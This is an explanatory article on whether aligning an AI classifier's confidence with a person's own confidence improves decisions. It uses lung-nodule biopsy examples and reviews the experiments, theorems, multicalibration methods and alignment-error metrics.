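# Does aligning an AI's confidence with human confidence improve expert decisions? The experimental evidence

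## Advice from a classifier, and what alignment means here

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model gives a person a prediction and the person makes the final decision. Examples include doctors choosing treatments, banks granting loans and committees admitting students. The model usually gives a confidence level with each prediction, on the assumption that the person will rely more on predictions with higher confidence.

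A doctor who finds a nodule, or small lump, on a scan of a patient's lung can order a biopsy, which removes tissue for testing, or wait and scan again. The medical review *Pulmonary nodules* reports that clinicians often make different choices when the risk of cancer is intermediate, and it names intermediate-risk nodules as the most plausible use for software that estimates the risk. Michelin, Labani and colleagues (2023), in *Potential added value of an AI software with prediction of malignancy*, ran one such program on nodules found by chance on emergency scans. They read a score below 50% as most likely benign, 50 to 75% as undetermined, and above 75% as probably malignant.

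A program like this is a classifier, which takes in data about a case and assigns the case to a class, here "malignant" or "benign". The AI confidence, written b, is the probability of malignancy that the program outputs. The human confidence, h, is the probability of malignancy the doctor would give before seeing that output. Both numbers refer to malignancy, unlike in ordinary speech, where confidence refers to one's own answer. A doctor who is 90% sure that a nodule is benign therefore has an h of 10%, and a classifier that predicts "benign" with 70% confidence has a b of 30%.

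The chance of cancer that justifies a biopsy depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as a needless biopsy, the doctor should order one whenever the chance exceeds 20%. At exactly 20%, a biopsy is four times as likely to be needless as to find a cancer, which offsets the difference in harm. A classifier that reports only "benign" is therefore of limited use to her, because the label covers both a nodule with a 2% chance of cancer and one with a 40% chance, which she should biopsy.

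She may also have information that the software lacks, such as the patient's history. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, computer scientists at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, allow for this information in their formal account of the setting. They consider it one of the main reasons to keep a person in charge of the decision, since she can weigh the classifier's confidence against her own.

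### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, at each confidence level, its stated probability matches how often the outcome occurs. Suppose the software gives 100 nodules an 80% chance of being malignant and another 200 a 10% chance. If it is calibrated, about 80 nodules in the first group and about 20 in the second are malignant. If only 60 in the first group are malignant, the software is overconfident at the 80% level.

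Raw scores do not have this property automatically. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* gives the example of a program that assigns images from dogs a score between 0 and 1 for a type of lymphoma. Developers have to compare the scores with the program's diagnostic accuracy and adjust them before a score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of the disease.

Calibration doesn't guarantee that a classifier's confidence is informative about an individual case. In a clinic where 30% of nodules are malignant, a program that gave every nodule 30% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the doctor distinguish malignant nodules from benign ones. A calibrated probability also averages over information the classifier doesn't have. A figure of 80% can be right for a hundred nodules as a group even if the patients' histories make some almost certainly malignant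 and put others at about even odds.

Still, people usually want a classifier that gives advice to be calibrated. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* gives the standard argument that when a model's probabilities match observed outcomes, clinicians can tell when to rely on its confidence.

### Answering twice

To find out whether they can, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without the advice. In the usual two-stage protocol, the person answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and may revise the answer. The design comes from psychologists who study how people take advice from one another, and who call it the judge–advisor system. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) traces it to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. One of the most robust findings of this research is that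 people give their own opinion too much weight compared with the advice.

Maron and colleagues used this protocol in a clinical setting with twelve German dermatologists, in a study described in the review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*. Each dermatologist classified 100 skin images as melanoma or a harmless mole. They then saw the same images again, with their earlier diagnosis and the classifier's output, and could change their diagnosis. Their average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, according to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*. This was still below the 81.9% that the classifier reached alone.

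If one group of doctors had worked with the classifier and another without it, some of that gap could have come from differences in skill or from one group drawing easier images. Comparing the same person on the same image removes both problems. The first answer is also the only direct record of human confidence before the AI has influenced it, and without that record nobody can measure how human confidence relates to the AI's.

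One weakness of the protocol is that committing to an answer can change how a person treats the advice that follows. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's confidence from the start, and eight had to record a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The eight who answered first later changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, equal to about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with the AI. A two-stage experiment may therefore understate how much an AI influences doctors in a clinic where they see its output from the start.

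A second look can change an answer even without advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings and their grading of the image in 9.7%. But no comparison group took a second look without the AI, so the rise in confidence cannot be attributed to the AI alone. Schultze and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment where students estimated distances between European capitals, because their control group also answered every question twice, with no advice in between. They also found that people who had received advice, particularly good advice, made more accurate first estimates on later questions, so first estimates late in a long session partly reflect earlier advice.

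### The puzzle

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used this kind of design to test whether calibrated confidence works as intended. They recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Participants looked at census details such as age, education and occupation and predicted whether the person described earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people, and the researchers had checked that these figures closely matched the outcomes.

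Participants who saw the AI's confidence understood it and acted on it, switching to the AI's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%. Those who did not see it relied on the AI about equally at all confidence levels. Alone, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Showing the AI's confidence did not significantly improve the accuracy of the assisted decisions, a result Zhang and colleagues called puzzling.

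Other studies had similar results. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that people gave better final answers when the advice looked more confident than its accuracy justified. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, yet after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. They seemed to weigh the AI's advice against their own judgment, since for each extra point of confidence a participant had beforehand, the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation fell by about 42%.

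Zhang and colleagues offered an explanation that needs no new theory. The cases where the AI had low confidence were also hard for people, and participants did worse than the AI at every level of its confidence. Knowing when to doubt the AI helps little if a person's own answer is no better. This is a serious alternative to the account that follows, although both could be true. It applies less to a doctor who has examined the patient.

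### The 2023 claim

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the problem in the confidence values themselves. They assume that a sensible person treats a higher value of either number as a stronger reason to act. If a doctor would order a biopsy when her confidence and the software's are both 70%, she would also order one when both are 80%.

Suppose that, among the nodules to which the software gives 60%, cancer is less common in those that worried the doctor at first sight than in the others, contrary to what one would expect. Perhaps what alarmed her was a kind of harmless scar. The classifier can still be calibrated, because 60% can be the correct rate for the whole set. But to make the best decisions, she might have to biopsy the nodules that worried her less and leave the ones that worried her more. Hardly any doctor would think of that rule, and one who did would have trouble defending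 it to a patient.

On this view, the missing condition is alignment between the two confidences, meaning that the true frequency of the outcome should never fall when human confidence, AI confidence or both rise. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, illustrate this with two groups of cases. If both the person and the AI are more confident about group A than group B, the outcome must not be more common in group B. When this holds, a person can follow the natural rule and still make the best decisions the two confidences allow.

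The doctor and the software can be perfectly aligned in this sense even if the doctor says 30% where the software says 70%, in case after case, as long as higher numbers go with more cancers. Alignment also does not guarantee good decisions. The argument concerns what a sensible decision-maker could achieve, and a tired or distrustful doctor may fall well short of that. Experiments are needed to test whether real people decide better when alignment is higher.

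### Other things called alignment

Most discussion of AI alignment is about whether an AI system's goals or values match what people want from it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe their problem as fundamentally different from that of using human feedback to bring the outputs of large language models closer to human preferences. A nodule classifier's confidence can be badly aligned with a doctor's even though the classifier's goals are not a concern.

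Studies of human–AI decisions that use the same word are more likely to cause confusion. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) use "confidence alignment" to mean that people's confidence in their own answers drifts towards the AI's. They observed this drift in an experiment with 270 participants, and it persisted after the AI was removed. The change is in the person, and it could distort the measurement of human confidence, which has to be taken before the advice is given. Fogliato and colleagues use "alignment" to mean that a radiologist's diagnosis agrees with the AI's. Zhang and colleagues describe "error boundaries" as aligned when people and the AI make mistakes on the same cases, which is bad for a team.

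### Experts and lay participants

An expert here is a person with professional training in the task at hand, such as the doctor in the example or the radiologists and dermatologists in the studies above. Paid online participants without such training are lay participants, however well they perform. Zhang and colleagues, for example, say that their participants were not experts at predicting incomes.

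In the preprint of their 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez describe their four tasks as ones in which a classifier supports "real human experts". The abstract in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has the more accurate "human decision makers". The tasks involved paintings, photographs of cities, sarcastic comments and census records. Vodrahalli and colleagues, who used the same four, explain that the tasks' designers meant them to be accessible to the general public. The later experiment by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, used a card game that requires only a basic grasp of probability.

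Much of the evidence about alignment comes from lay participants playing games, because such participants are plentiful and cheap to recruit, and a game lets researchers control what each player sees. Fogliato and colleagues give reasons for caution in applying this evidence to professionals. Experts may have deeply ingrained ways of making decisions, and some are reluctant to consult an algorithm at all. The 2023 argument applies to anyone who can roughly estimate the probability of an outcome. But researchers need to study radiologists, not just people playing a card game, to learn how well a radiologist's confidence predicts whether she is right and how much she changes her judgment when a classifier disagrees with her.

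## Why calibrated confidence can mislead, and what alignment guarantees

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez base their argument on a model of a single decision made with a classifier's advice. The doctor forms her confidence h from everything she knows about the case, and the classifier computes b from the part of that information it also has, such as the scan. The doctor sees both numbers, then orders a biopsy or waits. Each combination of decision and outcome has a utility, a number that measures how good the result is, and the doctor wants the highest average utility.

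The model includes randomness in two places. Doctors differ in how much the same nodule worries them, and one doctor may treat two patients differently even when h and b are the same for both, perhaps because resources were short that day.

The model treats human confidence, h, as having only a few levels, such as low, medium and high, because behavioural studies have found that people's confidence comes in a few distinct steps. It only requires these levels to be ordered, so the theory still applies to a badly calibrated doctor, such as one who feels 90% sure of cancer in nodules that turn out to be malignant half the time.

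The utilities must meet the mild condition that a right decision is better than a wrong one. They then determine the frequency of cancer above which a biopsy is the better choice. If M is the harm of missing a cancer and N is the harm of a needless biopsy, this threshold is N / (M + N). When M is four times N, the threshold is one fifth, the 20% of the earlier example. A doctor who knew how often nodules were malignant at every combination of h and b would do best to biopsy wherever that frequency exceeded the threshold. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) uses a decision-maker who knows the true frequencies and acts on them perfectly as the upper limit on what any real person can achieve.

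### Monotone policies

Real doctors don't have a table of those frequencies. The sensible doctor described earlier treats higher confidence, whether her own or the AI's, as a stronger reason to act. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this a monotone policy. Their model defines it precisely by holding fixed the chance factors behind her decision while the two confidences change.

This requirement is weak. Doctors meet it if they ignore the software, always obey it, or biopsy every patient. They also meet it if they need higher AI confidence to order a biopsy when they aren't already worried. The requirement excludes only rules under which a stronger signal would make a doctor switch from ordering a biopsy to waiting.

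A doctor could discover an exception to the natural rule only by counting the outcomes for each combination separately and then trusting those counts over the plain meaning of the numbers.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a person with a monotone policy "rational", which is open to dispute. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), a rational decision-maker uses the available information perfectly and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. She would abandon a monotone policy whenever the frequencies favored a different one. The 2023 argument therefore applies to people who have two confidence values, don't know how the two are related, and treat a higher value of either as stronger evidence. It does not show that calibrated confidence misleads a perfectly informed reasoner.

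### A calibrated classifier that misleads

Suppose the software gives every nodule either a 40% or a 60% chance of being malignant, the doctor's confidence is either low or high, and the four combinations are equally common. The share of malignant nodules in each combination is as follows.

| | AI confidence 40% | AI confidence 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor's confidence low** | 10% | 80% |
| **Doctor's confidence high** | 70% | 40% |

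The software is calibrated. Of the nodules it rates at 60%, half come from a cell where 80% are malignant and half from a cell where 40% are, so 60% are malignant overall. The other column averages to 40% in the same way. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since 55% of the nodules that worry her are malignant, compared with 45% of the others.

Numbers like these could arise if the harmless scars in the earlier example raise the software's risk estimate as well as the doctor's. When only the software's estimate is high, it may have detected a pattern that the doctor can't see, and when only the doctor is worried, she may know something about the patient's history.

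For simplicity, we treat the two possible mistakes as equally bad, so a correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the threshold for a biopsy is 50%. The best policy is to biopsy in the cells with 80% and 70% and wait in the others, which is right 75% of the time. But under this policy, a doctor who is worried about a nodule orders a biopsy if the software gives 40% and waits if it gives 60%.

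There are sixteen ways to assign a biopsy or a wait to the four cells, and only six are monotone. Biopsying everyone or no one is right half the time. Biopsying only when both confidences are high is right 45% of the time, following the doctor's confidence alone 55%, and following the software's alone 60%. The best of the six is to biopsy unless both confidences are low, which is right 70% of the time. Choosing among the six at random can't improve on that, so a doctor with a monotone policy is right at least five percentage points less often than with the best of all sixteen.

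She still does better than she or the software would do alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that, in general, the benefit of assistance depends on the combined value of the two signals, not on the AI's value alone. Here the two signals together yield 75%, fifteen points more than the software alone. A monotone policy captures ten of those points, so misalignment limits the benefit of advice but need not eliminate it.

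Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove in Theorem 3 that infinitely many situations have this structure, in which the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the person's confidence is informative and no monotone policy is optimal. The proof needs only one value of b at which the outcome is more frequent than the threshold when h is lower and less frequent when h is higher. Under a monotone policy, a biopsy is at least as likely in the cell with higher h as in the other. If it is more likely there, swapping the two cells' decisions improves both. If it is equally likely in both, the doctor gains by ordering fewer biopsies where h is higher or, if she orders none in either cell, by ordering some where h is lower. Each change breaks monotonicity and raises the average utility.

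A better classifier does not remove the problem, because the proof covers even the case where b is exactly the probability of cancer given everything the software can observe, which is usually the ultimate goal in machine learning. The doctor's confidence also depends on things the software cannot observe, so the frequency can still move in the wrong direction as h rises.

The theorem proves that such situations exist but not that they are common, and the harm in each depends on the threshold. With the 20% threshold of the earlier example, the best policy for the table above is to biopsy in every cell except the one with 10%. This policy is monotone, because the doctor acts unless both confidences are low, so misalignment doesn't harm her decisions. It harms them only if her threshold lies between 40% and 80%. Two clinics with identical software and doctors could therefore differ in whether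 misalignment harms their decisions, because they weigh a missed cancer differently.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a related and in one respect harsher result. They consider any fixed rule for turning the probabilities of two or more calibrated predictors into a yes or a no. Unless the rule in effect always defers to the same predictor, it will in some situations be less accurate than the worst of them. For instance, suppose the confidences in the example stay the same, but the frequencies become 60% and 30% in the top row and 20% and 90% in the bottom row. The columns still average 40% and 60%, and the rows still average 45% and 55%. But the accuracy of biopsying unless both confidences are low falls from 70% to 45%, while the doctor alone would be right 55% of the time.

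Neither party's calibration distinguishes the two tables. Peng and colleagues explain that a calibrated prediction generally stops being calibrated once one also considers the other party's prediction. The one exception they find is that a calibrated predictor can safely overrule the others when it gives exactly 0% or 100%, because no further information could change a certainty. In all other cases, choosing a good rule requires data on how the predictions and outcomes occur together.

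### What alignment guarantees

Alignment is a condition on exactly those joint frequencies. For any two combinations (h, b) and (h′, b′) with h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′, it requires that

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′),

where Y = 1 means that the nodule is malignant. The original table breaks the condition twice. Malignancy falls from 80% to 40% down the right-hand column and from 70% to 40% along the bottom row.

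When the condition holds, raising either confidence never moves the doctor from a cell above the threshold to one below it, so the best policy is monotone. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that this policy uses one cut-off for the AI's confidence at each level of h. For example, a doctor might biopsy above 60% when a nodule doesn't worry her and above 30% when it does. Alignment doesn't depend on the threshold, so the guarantee holds however she weighs the two mistakes.

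Real data seldom meet the condition exactly, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez allow a tolerance α. They permit setting aside a share of at most α/2 of the cases at each level of h. Among the remaining cases, the frequency must never fall by more than α when the confidences rise. Their Theorem 5 then guarantees that some monotone policy comes close to the best possible one:

loss in average utility ≤ α × (M + 1.5 N).

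The loss is the gap between the best policy of any kind and the best monotone one. M and N are again the harms of a missed cancer and a needless biopsy. A monotone policy may have the doctor biopsy in a cell where the cancer frequency is just below the threshold, because a cell with lower confidences has a frequency above it. The tolerance keeps the frequency in the first cell within α of the threshold, so the loss there is at most α × (M + N) per case. The additional half of N in the bound covers the cases set aside, which make up at most α/2 of the total and can each result in nothing worse than a needless biopsy.

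If both harms equal 1, the bound is 2.5α, so guaranteeing a loss of no more than five percentage points requires an α of 0.02 or less. For larger violations, the bound is of little practical use. In the original table, the largest fall is 40 points and the actual loss there was 0.05, but an α of 0.4 gives a bound of 1, the difference between always being right and always being wrong.

The theorem caps the gap but does not show that it is proportional to the largest violation, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe it in their 2025 paper. A large violation that never crosses the threshold adds nothing to the gap. Their card game illustrates the difference. They calculated the accuracy of the best monotone policy given the players' reported confidences, and it barely differed between the groups with high and low alignment. The accuracy of the players' final guesses differed more. If alignment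 helped those players, it probably did so mainly in some way other than by raising the best policy's accuracy, for instance by making a good rule easier to find.

### Recalibrating within each level of human confidence

A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the software separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, h. This is a form of multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 in research on algorithmic fairness. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within many groups at once, and here each group consists of the cases with the same level of h.

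Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove (Theorem 8) that if the stated confidence is within α/2 of the true frequency in every such group, again leaving aside a small share of cases, the classifier is aligned to within α. If one cell has a lower b than another, its frequency can exceed its b by at most α/2, and the other cell's frequency can fall short of its own b by at most α/2, so the first frequency cannot exceed the second by more than α.

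The simplest procedure uses bins. For each past case, the developer collects the software's original score, the eventual outcome and the doctor's confidence, h, recorded before she saw any advice. Within each level of h, the developer sorts the cases by score, divides them into bins of equal size and calculates the share of malignant nodules in each bin. For a new patient, the doctor enters her confidence, and the software finds the bin that matches her level and its own score, then displays that bin's share of malignant nodules. With enough cases, this has a high probability of producing a classifier that is both calibrated and aligned (Theorem 9). Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm instead looks repeatedly for a group whose average confidence is too far off and shifts that confidence, until no such group remains. It also works for groups that overlap, which levels of h never do.

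In the original example, when a nodule does not worry the doctor, the displayed confidence changes from 40% to 10% or from 60% to 80%. When a nodule worries her, it changes from 40% to 70% or from 60% to 40%. The new confidences satisfy the alignment condition, and the obvious rule of biopsying above 50% is right 75% of the time. The developer achieved this without new information about any patient, by working out the joint frequencies, which the doctor had little hope of discovering, and using them to set the displayed confidence.

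### What is left for the person

If the recalibration is exact, the true frequency equals b at every level of h, so the doctor's confidence adds no information once she knows the new b. The rule that reaches 75% doesn't use h. The software now weighs the classifier's confidence against the doctor's, which was supposed to be her job.

In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues notice the same effect in systems that merge a person's answer with a model's probabilities. If the model is fully multicalibrated to both parties, the merging step "collapses" into the model. They still endorse the 2023 remedy and argue that a good advisory model should be multicalibrated to the person's own confidence, so that it accounts for what only that person can see.

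The software still needs the doctor's first judgment. Without it, a score of 60% could mean an 80% chance of cancer or a 40% chance. She also decides how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy, and she may learn something after entering her confidence, such as a new test result. But what she knew beforehand affects the final number only through her rating of "low" or "high", so the software treats two nodules alike even if they worry her for quite different reasons.

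She may also count her own opinion twice. Suppose that after the recalibration she keeps her old habit of ordering a biopsy whenever her own confidence is high or the software gives more than 50%. She will then biopsy the worrying nodules that the software puts at 40%, although that 40% already takes her worry into account. She will be right 70% of the time, as before, even though her policy is monotone and the classifier is aligned. This is a realistic risk, because people consistently overweight their own opinion when they take advice.

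Alignment alone can still leave the doctor to weigh the two confidences. Suppose the frequencies were 20% and 55% in the top row and 60% and 65% in the bottom row. The software would be calibrated and aligned, but not multicalibrated. Alone, the software would be right 60% of the time and the doctor 62.5%. If the doctor combined the two confidences in the natural way, biopsying unless both were low, the decision would be right 65% of the time, which is the best possible. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suspect that methods aimed directly at alignment would need less data and computation than multicalibration, but they do not offer such a method.

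### The amount of data

Multicalibration needs many cases, because the developer has to estimate a separate frequency for every bin at every level of h. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez give a formula for a sufficient number (their Lemma 4). With K levels of human confidence, m bins, tolerance α and an accepted probability ξ that the procedure fails, each level needs

m × (2 ln(2Km/ξ) / α² + 2)

cases with known outcomes. Three levels, eight bins, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1 give about 9,900 cases per level, or nearly 30,000 if the levels are equally common. Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number, to about 39,500 per level. The formal guarantee for cases drawn at random is more demanding still, since it has to ensure that no level ends up short. With three equally common levels it comes to about 593,000 cases.

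These figures are cautious because they hold whatever the data look like, and smaller samples may do well in practice. In the card game, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 302 extra players to supply calibration data, excluded 42 of them for failing attention checks, and used five bins at each of four levels. The remaining players completed 24 rounds each, or about 6,200 in total. The largest violation fell from 0.20 to 0.12, a clear improvement but well short of perfect alignment. The researchers also knew the true share of red cards in every pile, so they could average those shares instead of estimating them from single draws. A hospital lacks this advantage because it learns only whether each nodule was malignant.

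It is nearly impossible for one doctor to meet this requirement. In the X-ray experiment described earlier, the eight veterinary radiologists who answered first made 10,560 provisional diagnoses between them. That is about enough for a single level, and the diagnoses were spread over 33 findings. A hospital could pool cases from many doctors, but it would then be aligning the software with the average doctor. A colleague who says "high" more readily than the rest would get numbers that don't match her own confidence.

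### Where the assumptions may fail

The theory covers decisions with two options and two possible outcomes. But a doctor who finds a suspicious nodule can also scan again in a few months, then decide with new information. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez think they could extend the analysis to several outcomes, but expect sequences of decisions to be much harder. They also assume that the decision-maker cares only about average utility, but acknowledge that someone whose decisions affect other people may want to be fair to individuals as well.

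Outcomes can be missing in a systematic way. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Corvelo Benz and colleagues raise this as a limitation of their analysis of learning, and it affects recalibration too. If a bank lends only when its officer or its software has high confidence, it will have almost no outcomes from which to calculate the bins where both had low confidence.

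A recalibrated tool depends on its user reporting her confidence consistently over time. Suppose the developer built the bins from accurate reports, but the doctor later enters the wrong level for one nodule in ten. In the four-cell example, following the number on the screen is then right 70% of the time, no better than the natural rule with the original software. With one wrong entry in five, it is right 65% of the time, which is worse. The example is unusually sensitive to errors because a wrong entry reverses the recommendation in every cell, but recalibration also has the most to offer in this kind of situation. Corvelo Benz and colleagues likewise warn that noisy reports can distort both measurements of alignment and attempts to improve it.

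Doctors might also misreport how worried they are. For nodules that the original software scored at 60%, the new tool shows 80% if the doctor enters "low" and 40% if she enters "high". A doctor who wanted support for a biopsy would therefore get a higher score by claiming that she was not worried. She also has to enter her assessment before seeing any advice, and in the X-ray experiment, radiologists who did so reported fewer of the findings that the AI had flagged.

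Alignment is specific to a particular person and particular software, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues assume that both the model and the degree of alignment stay fixed. But companies update their software and doctors gain experience. Either change can make the bins out of date, and the hospital would then have to collect new cases.

The evidence on monotone behaviour is more favourable. In the card game, the share of final guesses for red rose with both the player's own initial confidence and the AI's. This pattern is an average over many players, though. Some individuals may well have deviated from it, and Theorem 3 does not apply to anyone whose policy is not monotone.

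### Teams in which nobody records the person's confidence

Nalisnick and colleagues question whether useful confidence reports are available at all. They assume that a system sees only the person's answer, "malignant" or "benign", because people are usually poor at stating calibrated probabilities. Poor calibration is not a strong objection to the 2023 proposal, since alignment needs only confidence levels that are ordered and stable. But their assumption fits many workplaces, where the record contains a diagnosis and no degree of confidence.

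Under that assumption, they prove that merging the person's answer with the model's probabilities by formula loses the person's calibration under fairly general conditions, because a one-word answer cannot convey whether she was 55% or 95% sure. In a simulation, the merged prediction was perfectly calibrated within the groups of cases that the model could tell apart. It was off by an average of 0.09 within the groups that the person could tell apart when the person and the model relied on overlapping information, and by 0.14 when they relied on separate information.

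Their experiments also produced a parallel to the claim that better calibration need not mean better decisions. They merged 28,997 classifications of everyday images by 145 people with the predictions of a classifier whose calibration they varied. The best-calibrated version never gave the best merged prediction. The merging formula treats the person's and the model's answers as independent evidence, but both answers were based on the same picture, so the formula counted some of the evidence twice. The best-calibrated classifier did give the best result with medical images of skin lesions, where a simulated expert used only the patient's age and sex and the position of the lesion. No person made the final decision in these experiments, so they show a problem with combining information, not with human judgment.

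Nalisnick and colleagues also examine delegation, in which software assigns each case to either the person or the model. To delegate well, the software has to identify the cases in which the person is more accurate. The more fine-grained her expertise, the more of it the software has to reproduce, and eventually she may no longer be needed. If her advantage comes from information the software cannot observe, it can use only her average accuracy across cases with the same observed data, so it will sometimes send a case to the wrong party. They conclude that when a person has a lot of information the software lacks, combining her prediction with the model's is a more natural solution than delegating.

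## Measuring alignment and decision quality

To test whether alignment improves decisions, researchers need to measure both alignment and decision quality. In 2023, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proposed a way to measure alignment. It requires a record, for each past case, of the person's confidence before any advice, the AI's confidence and the outcome.

### Alignment error

They first sorted the confidence values into bins. For the 2023 data, they used eight bins of equal width for AI confidence and three bins for human confidence, "low", "mid" and "high", with about the same number of predictions in each of the three. Each combination of a human bin and an AI bin is a cell, for a total of 24. They then calculated how often the outcome occurred in each cell, ignoring cells with fewer than 30 predictions because frequencies based on so few are unreliable.

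The next step is to compare the cells. Two cells form an ordered pair if one has confidence at least as high as the other on both sides. If the outcome is less frequent in that cell, the pair is an alignment violation. The simplest measure is the number of violations. The maximum alignment error (MAE) is the size of the largest one, and the expected alignment error (EAE) is the average size over all N ordered pairs, where pairs without a violation count as zero:

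MAE = max [P(Y = 1 | h, b) − P(Y = 1 | h′, b′)]

EAE = (1/N) × Σ max(0, P(Y = 1 | h, b) − P(Y = 1 | h′, b′))

Both formulas cover all pairs with h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′. (Elsewhere in statistics, MAE usually stands for mean absolute error, which is unrelated.)

In the four-cell example of the previous section, there are five pairs of different cells to compare.

| Cell with lower confidence | Cell with higher confidence | Malignant in each | Violation |
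|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor low, AI 40% | Doctor low, AI 60% | 10%, 80% | none |
| Doctor low, AI 40% | Doctor high, AI 40% | 10%, 70% | none |
| Doctor low, AI 40% | Doctor high, AI 60% | 10%, 40% | none |
| Doctor low, AI 60% | Doctor high, AI 60% | 80%, 40% | 0.4 |
| Doctor high, AI 40% | Doctor high, AI 60% | 70%, 40% | 0.3 |

The two cells where only one party has high confidence do not form an ordered pair, because the doctor's confidence is higher in one and the software's is higher in the other. There are therefore two violations, and the MAE is 0.4.

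The violations add up to 0.7, but the 2023 and 2026 formulas for the EAE divide this sum by different numbers. The 2023 formula divides by the number of ordered pairs, which is nine because the formula, as written, also pairs each cell with itself. This gives an EAE of about 0.078. In their 2026 paper, Corvelo Benz and colleagues divide by the number of cells, which is four, and this gives 0.175. The difference grows with the number of bins. A three-by-eight grid has 216 ordered pairs but only 24 cells, so the 2026 formula gives a value nine times as high as the 2023 formula.

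Published EAE values therefore cannot be compared directly without knowing how researchers calculated them, which is sometimes unclear. The 2026 paper reports the same EAE values for the card game as the 2025 paper, which divided by the number of pairs. The 2026 paper's tables also refer to the 2023 definition, so its values were probably divided by the number of pairs too, despite the formula in its text.

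The MAE avoids this problem. If no cases are set aside, it is the smallest tolerance α at which the software counts as aligned, so it can be used directly in the bound on lost utility. But it depends on a single pair of cells, so one unusual cell can determine it.

Neither measure accounts for how common each cell is. If only one nodule in fifty fell in the cell where both confidences are high, both violations in the table would still count in full.

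### Calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) credits to Naeini and colleagues. ECE uses the AI's confidence and the outcomes but not the person's confidence. Researchers sort the cases into bins by AI confidence and, in each bin, find the gap between the average confidence and the frequency of the outcome. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases.

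The overconfident program described earlier rated 100 nodules at 80%, but only 60 of them were malignant. It rated the other 200 at 10%, and 10% of those were malignant. The gaps between the ratings and the actual rates are 0.2 and 0, and a third of the cases are in the first bin, so the ECE is about 0.067.

The software in the four-cell example has an ECE of zero but an MAE of 0.4. Conversely, if a fault halved every probability displayed by a calibrated and perfectly aligned program, its ECE would rise but its MAE would stay at zero, because alignment depends only on the order of the values. In the card game, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured an ECE of 0.036 in the least aligned group, compared with 0.055 and 0.090 in the two most aligned groups.

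### Bins, small samples and noisy reports

The number of bins affects both kinds of error. For the ECE, *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes a trade-off in which using few bins biases the estimate, while using many leaves some bins with one case or none and makes the estimate erratic. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that binning can lower the apparent ECE but never raise it, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out.

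Broad bins can hide misalignment in a similar way. In the four-cell example, merging the doctor's two levels leaves frequencies of 40% and 60%, and both violations disappear.

Merging AI confidence levels can also create apparent violations. Suppose that when the doctor's confidence is low, the frequency is 30% at an AI confidence of 40% and 60% at an AI confidence of 60%. When her confidence is high, the frequencies are 50% and 80%, so alignment is perfect. Suppose also that she and the AI usually disagree, so that the AI's confidence is 60% in nine in ten of her "low" cases and 40% in nine in ten of her "high" cases. If a researcher merged the two AI levels, the frequency would be 57% for "low" and 53% for "high", which looks like a violation.

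Small samples tend to make alignment look worse than it is. If two cells each contain 30 nodules and have a true malignancy rate of 50%, the measured rate will be more than ten points lower in the higher-confidence cell nearly one time in five, by chance alone. Chance differences in the other direction don't offset this, because the EAE counts them as zero. On average, such a pair adds about 0.05 to the sum of violations. The MAE is even more sensitive to chance because it is the largest violation among many pairs.

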